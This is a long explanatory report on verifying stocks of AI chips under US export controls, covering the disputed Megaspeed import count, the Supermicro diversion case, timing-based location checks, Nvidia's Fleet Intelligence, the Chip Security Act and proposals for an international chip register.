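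The number of objects to count depends on the unit:

| Unit | GPUs in each | Needed for 50,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPU | 1 | 50,000 |
| Typical AI server | 8 | 6,250 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 72 | About 694 |

Each Blackwell GPU has two pieces of silicon in one package, so a clerk who counted the pieces would get twice the total of one who counted GPUs. Two honest clerks can therefore seem to disagree about the same stock unless both state their unit.

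GPUs, boards, servers and racks each have their own serial numbers. If the manufacturer records which GPUs went into which rack, an inspector can read the serial number of a 72-GPU rack and look up the numbers of all its GPUs. This works only if nobody has changed the rack's contents. In some smuggling cases, people removed the accelerators from servers after an inspection, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*.

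Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most capable AI chips to China. The rules have changed several times and now allow China to buy some older models, but shipping Blackwell chips there without a licence has always been illegal, even though the same rack can be legal in Malaysia.

A Chinese company could still rent a rack of AI chips in Malaysia. Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company that is the subject of the largest disputed count, leased Nvidia capacity to the Chinese company Alibaba at many of its sites, and Nvidia said such services were permitted. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules on this kind of remote use. It also introduced licence requirements for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe*.

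### Who visits the buyers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) inspects exports after shipment as part of what it calls end-use checks. Its agents have no police powers abroad and depend on the host government. Singapore, for example, does not enforce other countries' export controls but does investigate fraud and breaches of its own laws, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026).

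Manufacturers also arrange inspections of customers' chips. Nvidia sells most of its data-centre GPUs through distributors and server makers, so it may never deal with the final owner. In late 2024, after a request from the Commerce Department, it reportedly asked the server makers Supermicro and Dell to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia. Liberal.gr's *Nvidia* relays a report by The Information in which five unnamed smugglers said that Supermicro's recent checks had not caught them. Smugglers who escaped are the ones available to talk, so their accounts don't show how often the checks failed.

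A company that checks its own customers may lose sales if it finds a problem. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, and told a Senate committee that he had not reported the relationship to Nvidia's board or the government. None of this makes Nvidia's figures wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to check them.

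The CFE Treaty set how many inspections each country had to accept and how much notice it would get. Megaspeed had no such obligations to the United States. Until the new rule, sellers generally needed no American licence to ship chips to Malaysia, so there was usually no licence that could have set the number of inspections or the penalty for refusing one.

Labour is probably not the main obstacle to a thorough count. If one person can scan a box every minute, ten people could scan a warehouse of 6,250 boxed servers in about ten and a half hours. They would need access to every box, a reliable list to compare with the scans and some way to tell what was inside.

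### The Megaspeed ledger

Megaspeed began operating under that name in 2023 and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia in less than three years. Bloomberg compared Megaspeed's imports with what Nvidia's staff had seen. *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* summarises the results from December 2025, and Stanciuc (2026) reports further findings from the following November in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*.

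| Entry | Nvidia GPUs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Imported from 2023 to November 2025 | At least 136,000 | Malaysian and Indonesian customs records |
| Included in Nvidia's count for US officials | 50,000 too few, or about 86,000 if the comparison is with the figure above | Nvidia's count of sales through its partners |
| Blackwell GPUs seen in data centres | A few thousand | Nvidia's visits |
| GPUs seen in separate warehouses | Not disclosed | Nvidia's visits |

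The 136,000 GPUs cost at least $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 each. Megaspeed completed most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a new American permit system for the region was due to start (the Trump administration scrapped it). Such a rush could leave an honest company with more hardware than it had room to install.

The table contains two gaps. The first is between two sets of records. Nvidia's count was 50,000 short of the number sold, which does not by itself show that any chips had left a warehouse. The second is between the chips imported and the chips seen. Blackwell products made up more than half of Megaspeed's imports. If that means more than half of the chips, Megaspeed had imported over 68,000 Blackwell chips, and Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand in the data centres.

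In the bookkeeping equation, Megaspeed's opening stock in 2023 was presumably close to zero, and customs records give a minimum for arrivals. Departures are harder to establish. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export or re-export advanced American AI chips. Its trade ministry says it never gave one to Megaspeed's local subsidiary, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed*, so authorised departures from Malaysia after that date should be zero. But most of the chips arrived before the permit rule, and for about two months they could have left without a Malaysian permit, though American law would still have forbidden sending them on to China.

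### What Nvidia said about the missing chips

In mid-November 2025 Nvidia said it had confirmed through visits that the GPUs its partners had shipped to Megaspeed were where they should be. In December it made a weaker statement, that it had identified "substantially" all of the products, and said it would visit again. Both statements may leave out chips that Megaspeed bought from sellers other than Nvidia's partners.

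An Nvidia official said that staff had inspected separate warehouses as well as the data centres, and that the hardware had not gone to China. The official would not say whether the number of chips in storage matched the number missing from the data centres. A count of the stored chips would have settled much of the question of where the missing ones were. If 60,000 were missing, finding 60,000 in storage would account for them all. Finding only 10,000 would still confirm that Megaspeed kept chips in warehouses, but would leave 50,000 unaccounted for.

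Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators. Two of the eight told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment. An error in the list of sites could explain the discrepancy as well as a deliberately false list could.

Huang gave a less reassuring account to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. Malaysiakini's *Nvidia* reports that he said Nvidia's team in Malaysia had found no evidence of diversion, but that some hardware was still in boxes and Megaspeed seemed not to want the team to inspect some of them. When Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, learned of this, he put Megaspeed on an internal no-sale list. The US government dates the listing to June 2025. If Huang's account is right, Nvidia's inspectors had met resistance five months before the company told Bloomberg that everything was in place. Later visits might have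 resolved the problem, but Nvidia has not published a count that shows this.

According to Stanciuc's source, Teter had previously given a White House official a different reason, bad publicity about Alice Huang. Of the two reasons, only a blocked inspection is some evidence about the boxes.

The ban also didn't stop deliveries. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025, worth about $787 million and enough to fill 243 racks. The chips may have come from a server maker or reseller that had bought them earlier, in which case they could have been delivered even if Nvidia had stopped its own sales.

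### Explanations and the evidence for each

A gap of this size has many possible causes, and several could be true at once:

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Nvidia finished its count before the last shipment arrived | The dates of the count and the delivery |
| Customs recorded the same servers in Malaysia and again in Indonesia | The same serial numbers on both sets of forms |
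| The two lists used different units | Invoices that give the number of GPUs in each product |
| Megaspeed bought some chips outside Nvidia's partner network | Resellers' invoices that match the serial numbers in stock |
| The chips are in boxes that nobody has counted | A full count of the warehouses, with tests of the contents |
| Faulty chips went back to the manufacturer | Repair and replacement records |
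| Megaspeed passed chips to another company in the region | Transfer papers and a visit to the new owner |
| Someone sent the chips to China | Freight records, or the same serial numbers at a Chinese site |

The first seven explanations don't necessarily involve a breach of export controls, although an undisclosed transfer might. If the November shipment was the only late one, the first explanation could account for at most 17,544 GPUs, leaving a gap of about 32,500. Customs records could also be too low, since Bloomberg's figure is a minimum, and the true gap would then be larger.

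Electricity bills would help check the number of installed chips. A Blackwell GPU and its share of the surrounding equipment use more than a kilowatt at full load, so 50,000 of them would need over 50 megawatts. If Megaspeed's landlords supplied far less power, the chips could not all have been running there. They could still have been in storage, where they use no power.

The company's accounts are another rough check. Megaspeed reported $3 billion of assets in 2024, up from $33 million a year earlier, but less than $1 million of cash spent on investments. Leases or supplier credit might explain the difference. Assets can also include payments for goods that have not arrived, so nobody can work out the number of chips from the $3 billion.

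Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. On 12 November 2026 it said that it had cooperated with American inspections and hired a US law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If the firm found every GPU using serial numbers supplied independently by Nvidia or the server makers, the claim that those chips had gone to China would be very hard to sustain. A census based on Megaspeed's own list would show only that the company had the GPUs it listed.

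### A serial number in Shanghai

A serial number can quickly identify a rack's model and manufacturer. In November 2026 a Chinese company, Shanghai Shuoyao, offered a server rack as security for a bank loan, and the documents included its serial number. The rack was at a Shanghai data centre with ties to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database and identified the rack as a GB300 NVL72 made by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had once said that such systems were too big to smuggle.

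Gigabyte at first declined to say who had bought the rack. Within days it announced that it had shipped the hardware to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Gigabyte had matched serial numbers to a Malaysian customer and a delivery in late 2025, according to Astera's *Gigabyte выяснила происхождение обнаруженных в Китае серверов Nvidia*. The company said it did not know how the equipment reached China.

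The date and country fit Megaspeed's GB300 imports, but they don't show that Megaspeed ever owned this rack. One rack holds 72 GPUs, about 0.14% of a gap of 50,000. Like the sighting of an untagged missile under Fetter and Garwin's scheme, its discovery points to a breach but doesn't reveal how many others there are. The rack was found only because a borrower wrote a genuine serial number on a loan document, which careful smugglers would avoid doing.

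### The investigations in December 2026

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officials made an on-site check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the statement describes as its chief executive. The statement gives no count of chips from that visit. Most of Megaspeed's operations are in Malaysia, where Singaporean officials have no authority, so even a thorough check in Singapore would have covered only part of the stock.

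The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation but has not announced charges against Megaspeed. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so they need a licence for any item covered by US export rules and should expect a refusal. Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion but, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out, did not say that any had occurred. The listing can limit future purchases, but it does not locate the chips that Megaspeed has or had.

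Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, criticised the Commerce Department for taking so long to act against Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Members of Congress also want to know what the government told Nvidia about its customer, and one Republican senator has demanded the department's letters to Nvidia, according to Gioino's *Troubling and potentially telling* (2026).

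Malaysia's trade ministry is working with customs officials to find out whether anyone re-exported the chips. This inquiry could be the most useful one for the count because it has access to exit records, though smugglers may have described the chips as something else. Singapore is examining whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the authorities had questioned Alice Huang and released her because they had no basis to prosecute, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*.

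Huang told the Senate that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, and attributed the leak to "our customers' customers' customer". He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible but was still investigating.

### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 the U.S. Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send AI servers to China (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker.

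According to prosecutors, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming it would use them itself. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. At Megaspeed's average import price, that would be about 15,000 GPUs. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators showed the manufacturer's auditors, and later the Commerce Department, thousands of non-working replicas at warehouses and passed them off as the missing servers.

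The audit took place in August 2025, and the Commerce Department's inspection followed in December. Even if the audit had exposed the replicas, it would have done so more than two months after the last of the $510 million worth of servers left. The IAEA tries to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium within a month. A similar target for AI chips would require much more frequent visits or a way to check between visits.

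Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The court plans to sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gave 2 November 2026 as Liaw's trial date and described Chang as a fugitive. Both men are presumed innocent. In mid-November, Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* still described the allegations as unproven in court.

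Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which says the alleged conduct broke its rules and that it is cooperating with the US government. UA.News' *In the US, Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* reports that the company said in August that an independent review had found its current senior managers did not know about the scheme. Singapore is also investigating the company and has complained of limited cooperation, which Supermicro disputes.

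The indictment does not name the Southeast Asian buyer. Bloomberg Government's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) identifies it as a company based in Bangkok and, citing unnamed sources, lists Alibaba among the final customers. Alibaba denies receiving the servers.

### What a box can prove

Scanning the label on a box confirms only that the label is there. Opening the box shows whether it contains something that looks like a server. To rule out an empty case with the right label, the inspector can switch the server on and run ordinary management software, which should show each GPU's model and serial number.

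The software could be a fake that displays whatever number its owner chooses. A stronger test uses a secret key that the manufacturer built into the GPU. The inspector sends a new random number, the GPU signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. As with Fetter and Garwin's electronic tags for missiles, a forger could not pass the test by replaying a recording of an earlier one.

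Inspectors would not have to test every server. Suppose a warehouse has 5,000 boxed servers and 1,000 are replicas. If inspectors pick 14 at random and switch them on, the chance of finding at least one replica is:

1 − 0.8^14 ≈ 0.96

If all 5,000 chips were replicas, testing one would be enough to detect the substitution, while scanning every label would find no replicas as long as the labels matched the list. A few tests of what is inside the boxes are therefore more useful for detecting replicas than a complete count of the labels.

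The tests are harder to arrange in a warehouse than in a data centre. A GB300 rack needs more than 100 kilowatts at full load and a liquid-cooling system, which an ordinary warehouse won't have. Inspectors could choose single servers and watch them as they are moved to a test bench or a nearby data centre. An owner might object that opening new equipment could damage it or affect the warranty. The parties could deal with this in the sales contract, before any suspicion arises.

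A successful test shows where a GPU is on one day. If $510 million worth of servers can leave in about three weeks, the result soon goes out of date. Inspectors could put each tested server back in its box and seal it, as the IAEA does with containers of uranium, and later check the seals without switching anything on. The owner would have to break the seal to install the server. After that, the GPUs would be running much of the time, and software such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence could collect reports from them without another visit.

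## Checking an AI chip's location remotely

A running chip's location reports help with a count only if the owner can't fake them. GPS readings are easy to fake, and GPS signals often can't get into a data centre. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites a GPS attack that cost researchers about $200. The study recommends timing the chip's replies to messages. No message can travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

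### From milliseconds to kilometres

The check adds a clock to the signature test that an inspector could run on a GPU from a warehouse:

1. A server at a known place, a *landmark*, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key, and the server stops the clock when the signed answer arrives.
3. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

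Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If the answer arrives after 1 ms, the message and the reply covered at most 300 km between them, so the chip is within 150 km of the server. Light is about a third slower in the glass fibre that carries most long-distance internet traffic. If the signal stayed in fibre, the chip is within about 100 km. In general:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

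In an example from IAPS, a landmark in Osaka times two chips that should both be in Japan. One is in Tokyo, but the buyer of the other has resold it to a company in Shanghai. The delays come from real measurements between data centres:

| Chip's true location | Round trip | Maximum distance through fibre | Maximum distance at light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 9.33 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
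| Shanghai | 48.48 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |

China lies outside the 933 km circle, so the Tokyo chip passes. The 4,848 km circle includes both Japan and China, so the measurement can't establish that the Shanghai chip is in a permitted country, and someone should investigate. The smuggler could pay for a faster connection, but Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka. Even over a straight fibre, the round trip would take 13.6 ms, too slow to match the Tokyo chip.

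A straight radio or laser link could in theory do it in 9.1 ms, because signals travel through air at almost the speed of light. Using the light-speed limit would prevent this, but the Tokyo chip's circle would then grow to 1,400 km and reach Shanghai, so an honest chip would fail the check. IAPS expects honest chips to fail often under the light-speed limit, perhaps more than half the time. The fibre limit is probably the better choice against ordinary smugglers, who would struggle to build a chain of radio relays across the East China Sea.

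### Several servers and slow networks

A second server narrows the area, because the chip must be inside both circles. If two servers are 150 km apart and each places the chip within 100 km of itself, the overlap is 50 km wide and about 130 km long, and covers a seventh of the area of either circle. Servers in other directions can shrink it further.

The results depend heavily on how close the servers are. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, timed rented GPUs. For a machine in Sofia, only 30 landmarks answered, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and the test couldn't rule out Reykjavik. For an Nvidia B200, they used 169 measuring devices from a public network and discarded one whose registered location was impossible given its timing. The nearest of the others had a round trip of 0.79 ms, so the chip was at most 79 km away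 from it. Together, the devices placed the chip within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named.

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route, and queues delay it further. IAPS found that a round trip from Seoul to Shanghai averaged about 356 ms, slightly longer than one from Seoul to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. If congestion adds 2 ms to a 1 ms round trip, the fibre limit on the chip's distance grows from 100 km to 300 km. The larger circle still contains the chip but locates it less precisely.

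A fast answer shows that a chip is near the server, but a slow one shows very little because owners can also add delay on purpose. IAPS suggests setting a maximum delay for each area and treating any slower chip as possibly in a prohibited country. It estimates that a few dozen landmark servers would be enough worldwide, with most of the extra ones near China and Russia.

### What the check assumes about the key

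The method assumes that the secret key is still inside the chip. If someone extracts the key, they can put it in a decoy computer in Tokyo and run the GPU in Shanghai, and the decoy will pass every check. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting the key the main security issue. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design its security features to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. These attackers could use laboratory tools such as focused ion beams.

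An attack's usefulness depends largely on how much work each chip takes. An attack that took a laboratory several days for each key would be of little use to someone smuggling 10,000 GPUs, though it might suit a government that wanted a few hundred.

The landmark servers also have to be trustworthy. IAPS cites research in which attackers who controlled a third of the servers shifted an estimated location by about 700 km. Servers inside China would give more precise readings there, but Chinese agencies could tamper with them more easily.

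Location checks are also harder near borders. Kaliningrad, in Russia, is only about 100 km from Gdansk, in Poland, and IAPS estimates that a private fibre between them would cost roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Signals on that line can't exceed the strict fibre limit, but they can make a chip look closer than it is to a system that shrinks its circles to allow for ordinary congestion. To tell the two cities apart, a landmark in Gdansk would have to require replies in under a millisecond, and some chips that really are in Poland would miss that limit.

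### Chips that do not answer

A chip can respond to a location check only if it has power, a network connection and working software, so a chip in transit or storage can't. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that timing can't detect a diversion between export and installation. A chip running in a Chinese data centre also won't respond if the data centre blocks messages from the landmarks, so a smuggler doesn't have to fake its location. A missing response therefore doesn't show whether a chip is in storage, faulty or diverted.

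One remedy is a check-in deadline. Suppose 100,000 chips must check in once a week, and 1% (an invented figure) of those that haven't been smuggled miss the deadline because of faults, maintenance or network trouble. That is about 1,000 false alarms a week. If smugglers have taken 100 chips and none of those check in, only about one in 11 of the chips that miss the deadline has been smuggled.

Flagging a chip only after it misses its check four weeks in a row would remove many of the false alarms, but chips that have failed permanently would still be flagged. In one group of 1,056 GPUs that Avellar and Grunewald cite, technicians replaced about 0.45% a year, which would be roughly nine a week among 100,000. The delay would also give smugglers more time to move chips before anyone noticed. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of servers left for China in about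 three weeks.

Owners could also declare chips as stored before switching them off, naming the warehouse and the expected restart date. Inspectors would then visit a sample of the warehouses. Late forms, mislabelled pallets and shipments stuck in customs would cause false alarms. Storage time would need a limit, like New START's 30-day limit on missiles in transit, because otherwise an owner could keep declaring smuggled chips as stored indefinitely.

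Avellar and Grunewald propose another check that works on silent chips. The inspecting agency picks serial numbers at random, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send those chips by courier to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If 10% of a company's chips are in China, 30 requests have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. A smuggler might still fly a chip back from Shanghai to Singapore in time, but would have to smuggle it a second time to do so.

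Late parcels would often cause false alarms. If an honest owner has a 5% chance of missing the deadline for each chip (again an invented figure), the chance that at least one of 30 parcels is late is 79%. The agency would have to check how many were late and whether the missing chips ever turned up. It would also have to test the chips that arrived, to rule out replicas.

Hardware fingerprints address the problem of a stolen key, but not of a chip that doesn't respond. Tee and Happel make parts of a GPU race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they succeed depends on tiny manufacturing differences, so it varies from chip to chip. Before sale, the manufacturer would record each chip's results for many starting numbers, or seeds. A server would later send the chip one of those seeds, using each only once, and compare the result with the record.

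In tests on 24 Nvidia H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. At that rate, testing 100,000 honest chips once each would misidentify about 1,200. Running the test twice and keeping the better match raised accuracy to 100%, but with so few chips tested, the true figure could be as low as 98.5%. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that the fingerprints survive transport, restarts and changes in temperature, any of which could cause more false alarms.

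Each run also takes about 2.9 seconds, much longer than a network message takes. If the running time varies by 1%, or 29 ms, the maximum distance through fibre changes by 2,900 km. An owner who managed to run the test 1% faster could hide a move of that distance.

A stronger measure, which IAPS calls "region locking", is to make chips slow down or stop working when they can't confirm their location. A smuggler would then gain little from preventing a chip from responding to location checks. But a network fault could shut down an honest customer's computers, and many governments would object to buying hardware that a foreign company could switch off.

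### What Fleet Intelligence reports

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is mainly a tool for managing data centres. As NVIDIA (2026) describes it, the customer installs a small program, or agent, on each server that holds GPUs. The agent sends data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and the customer sees the results on a dashboard. They include:

- an inventory of GPUs across all the customer's sites
- power use, temperature and how busy each GPU is
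- hardware faults
- whether the GPU's built-in software is genuine and unaltered

Nvidia has published the agent's code so that customers can check what it does. The software shows where each GPU is but can't disable it, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*.

An Nvidia official said before the release that the software would estimate location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. This is the timing method, with Nvidia's servers as the landmarks. Cryptographic proof that the hardware is genuine works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper chips, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains. On Hopper, auditors would have to put more trust in software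 the customer controls.

The system was optional for customers at first. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly began requiring Southeast Asian companies to use it if they wanted to become official cloud partners. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence. The system will let operators show the identity and location of their GPUs when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security audits them. Nvidia also promised physical checks after delivery, but according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*, it has not disclosed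 any penalties for refusing. Nor has it given a timetable for the requirement or said exactly how the audits will confirm a location.

Nvidia says that the system covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Megaspeed alone imported more than that, at least 136,000. The worldwide stock of AI chips runs into the millions, and if it were 10 million, 100,000 would be 1% of it. *Should We Track AI Chips?*, by CSET and Tavenner, cites one estimate that over 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, more than four times the system's coverage.

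Coverage should grow under the new requirement, but the GPUs enrolled so far don't represent the rest well. Smugglers had strong reason not to enroll while the system was voluntary, and boxed chips like those at Megaspeed can't run the agent.

### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia could drop its requirement whenever it liked. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make some form of checking compulsory for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version unanimously in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main provisions:

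- Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip to a prohibited country.
- The mechanism can be software, hardware or a physical measure. Periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site qualify.
- Also within a year, the department must issue a rule requiring a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is not in a prohibited country. The rule must allow reasonable time for repairs and cover signs of tampering.
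- The department must assess stronger mechanisms within two years. It then has two more years in which it may require them.
- The department may keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, but doesn't have to.

The committee's text would let the department choose audits without any timing checks, although news reports often describe the bill as a tracking law. Rehman objects that "periodic" visits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them.

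Read literally, the reporting rule would cover any chip that still does not respond after the time allowed for repairs, including broken chips and chips in storage. Unless the department lets owners declare such chips, BIS could receive thousands of reports about chips that have not moved.

The bill is not yet law. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last leader to approve adding it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for the last half century.

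### Feasibility, security and cost

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Two weeks later Nvidia made its own tracking software compulsory for a class of customers, which makes the association's claim hard to defend. No one has yet publicly tested the software against an owner who is trying to cheat.

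Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that tracking features would give attackers a new way into the chips, and that owners could send the messages used to check location through proxies. A proxy adds delay, so it can't make a distant chip look closer unless it has the chip's key. The worry about attackers is more serious, because any program that accepts outside messages may have flaws, and a worldwide list of chip locations would interest thieves and foreign militaries. China's internet regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, which Nvidia denies having.

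The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The committee's text would also require a report after a failed check.

Running the checks looks cheap. IAPS estimated that setting up a system and maintaining it for several years would cost less than $1 million. Avellar and Grunewald's estimate is higher, at up to $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. At the average price Megaspeed paid, $12.5 million would buy about 370 GPUs. Neither estimate covers investigating the alarms, which could easily cost more than the servers. Hoefer expects honest companies to bear most of this burden.

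CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, takes a position between the two sides. It describes the cost as feasible but "non-trivial", and predicts that the system would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but argues that the system's significant shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends combining timing checks with physical inspections of suspicious cases, and having an independent organisation run the servers so that a chipmaker would not be checking on its own customers.

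### Renting a chip that never moves

A chip can pass every location check while someone in another country uses it. A Chinese company can rent GPUs abroad, as Alibaba did from Megaspeed. It can then send its data to them over the internet and download the finished AI model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls this kind of remote access a path of least resistance for organisations trying to avoid export controls.

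Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has 10,000 GPUs, and a Chinese company rents 3,000 of them for a 30-day month. The company gets 3,000 × 720 hours = 2.16 million GPU-hours, as much as if it had owned them. A count by location still records all 10,000 GPUs in Malaysia and none in China.

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap by controlling shipments. According to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*, exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre that serves customers from countries barred from buying them. Eastland describes the rule as a first step towards keeping Chinese companies away from clusters big enough to train advanced models.

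A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over the renting itself, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The AI Overwatch Act, which congressional leaders have also approved for the defence bill, contains provisions on remote access too.

Timing checks can't enforce any of these rules. Fleet Intelligence can show that a GPU in Malaysia ran at full load all month, but not who paid for it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors check how much computing each cloud company provides to each customer, and they rate these audits as moderately effective. Customers can hide their owners behind shell companies, so an auditor might find all 2.16 million GPU-hours in the records and still attribute them to a company in Singapore.

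## Proposals for an international register of AI chips

American export checks start from sales records and cover only chips sold abroad. An international register would list the AI chips in every member country, including those still in boxes, switched off or broken. No such register exists, but researchers have designed parts of one, mostly by borrowing rules from missile treaties and nuclear safeguards.

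### Baker's chip accounts

The fullest plan for a register is in an appendix to Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification. Baker uses the plan to argue that inspectors could keep reliable accounts of AI chips mainly with methods that have worked before, but doesn't recommend it as a policy.

Under the treaty that Baker imagines, each country would:

- make sure that every advanced AI chip has a unique identifier and any other features the treaty requires
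- tell an international organisation where each chip is, along with its specifications and identifier, and keep that information current
- report the machines that make the chips in the same way
- keep data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites, elimination sites (where workers destroy old chips) or, for a limited time, in transit between them

The location rule does the same job as New START's list of permitted places for missiles.

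Baker proposes a separate kind of inspection for each way of cheating:

| Type of cheating | What inspectors do |
|---|---|
| Diversion | Pick identifiers at random from a site's list and ask to see those chips |
| Undeclared chips at a declared site | Count the chips in the server rooms, read some identifiers and search the other rooms |
| Tampering | Pick chips at random and check that nobody has altered them |
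| False destruction | Watch workers destroy the chips, with help from unattended cameras |

An inspector can detect diversion by choosing chips from the list and looking for them in the data centre, and can detect undeclared chips by choosing chips in the data centre and looking for them on the list. Suppose a data centre lists 10,000 chips, but has sent 500 of them abroad and replaced them with 500 unregistered ones. A count would still match the list, but checking 50 random identifiers by either method would have about a 92% chance of exposing the swap.

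An owner might also carry unregistered chips from room to room ahead of the inspectors, so Baker would station people at the exits of the building and of any room inspectors haven't searched yet. Inspectors would also compare the building with its plans to look for secret rooms.

New chips would enter the register at the factory. Inspectors could attach instruments to the chip-making machines, compare the factory's purchases of materials with its declared output, and perhaps monitor the gates. An AI chip fits in a pocket, so monitoring the gates would be harder than at Votkinsk, where American inspectors could ignore any load too small to hold an SS-20 missile. But the aim is to detect thousands of missing chips, which would be harder to smuggle out than a few.

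Baker counts at least five layers of defence against hidden chips and three against tampering, and thinks some layers would catch a violation at least 90% of the time. If five independent layers each caught only half of attempts, a cheat would get past all of them about 3% of the time. But the layers are probably not independent, because a government that shuts out inspectors disables several at once.

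### The chip that left this morning

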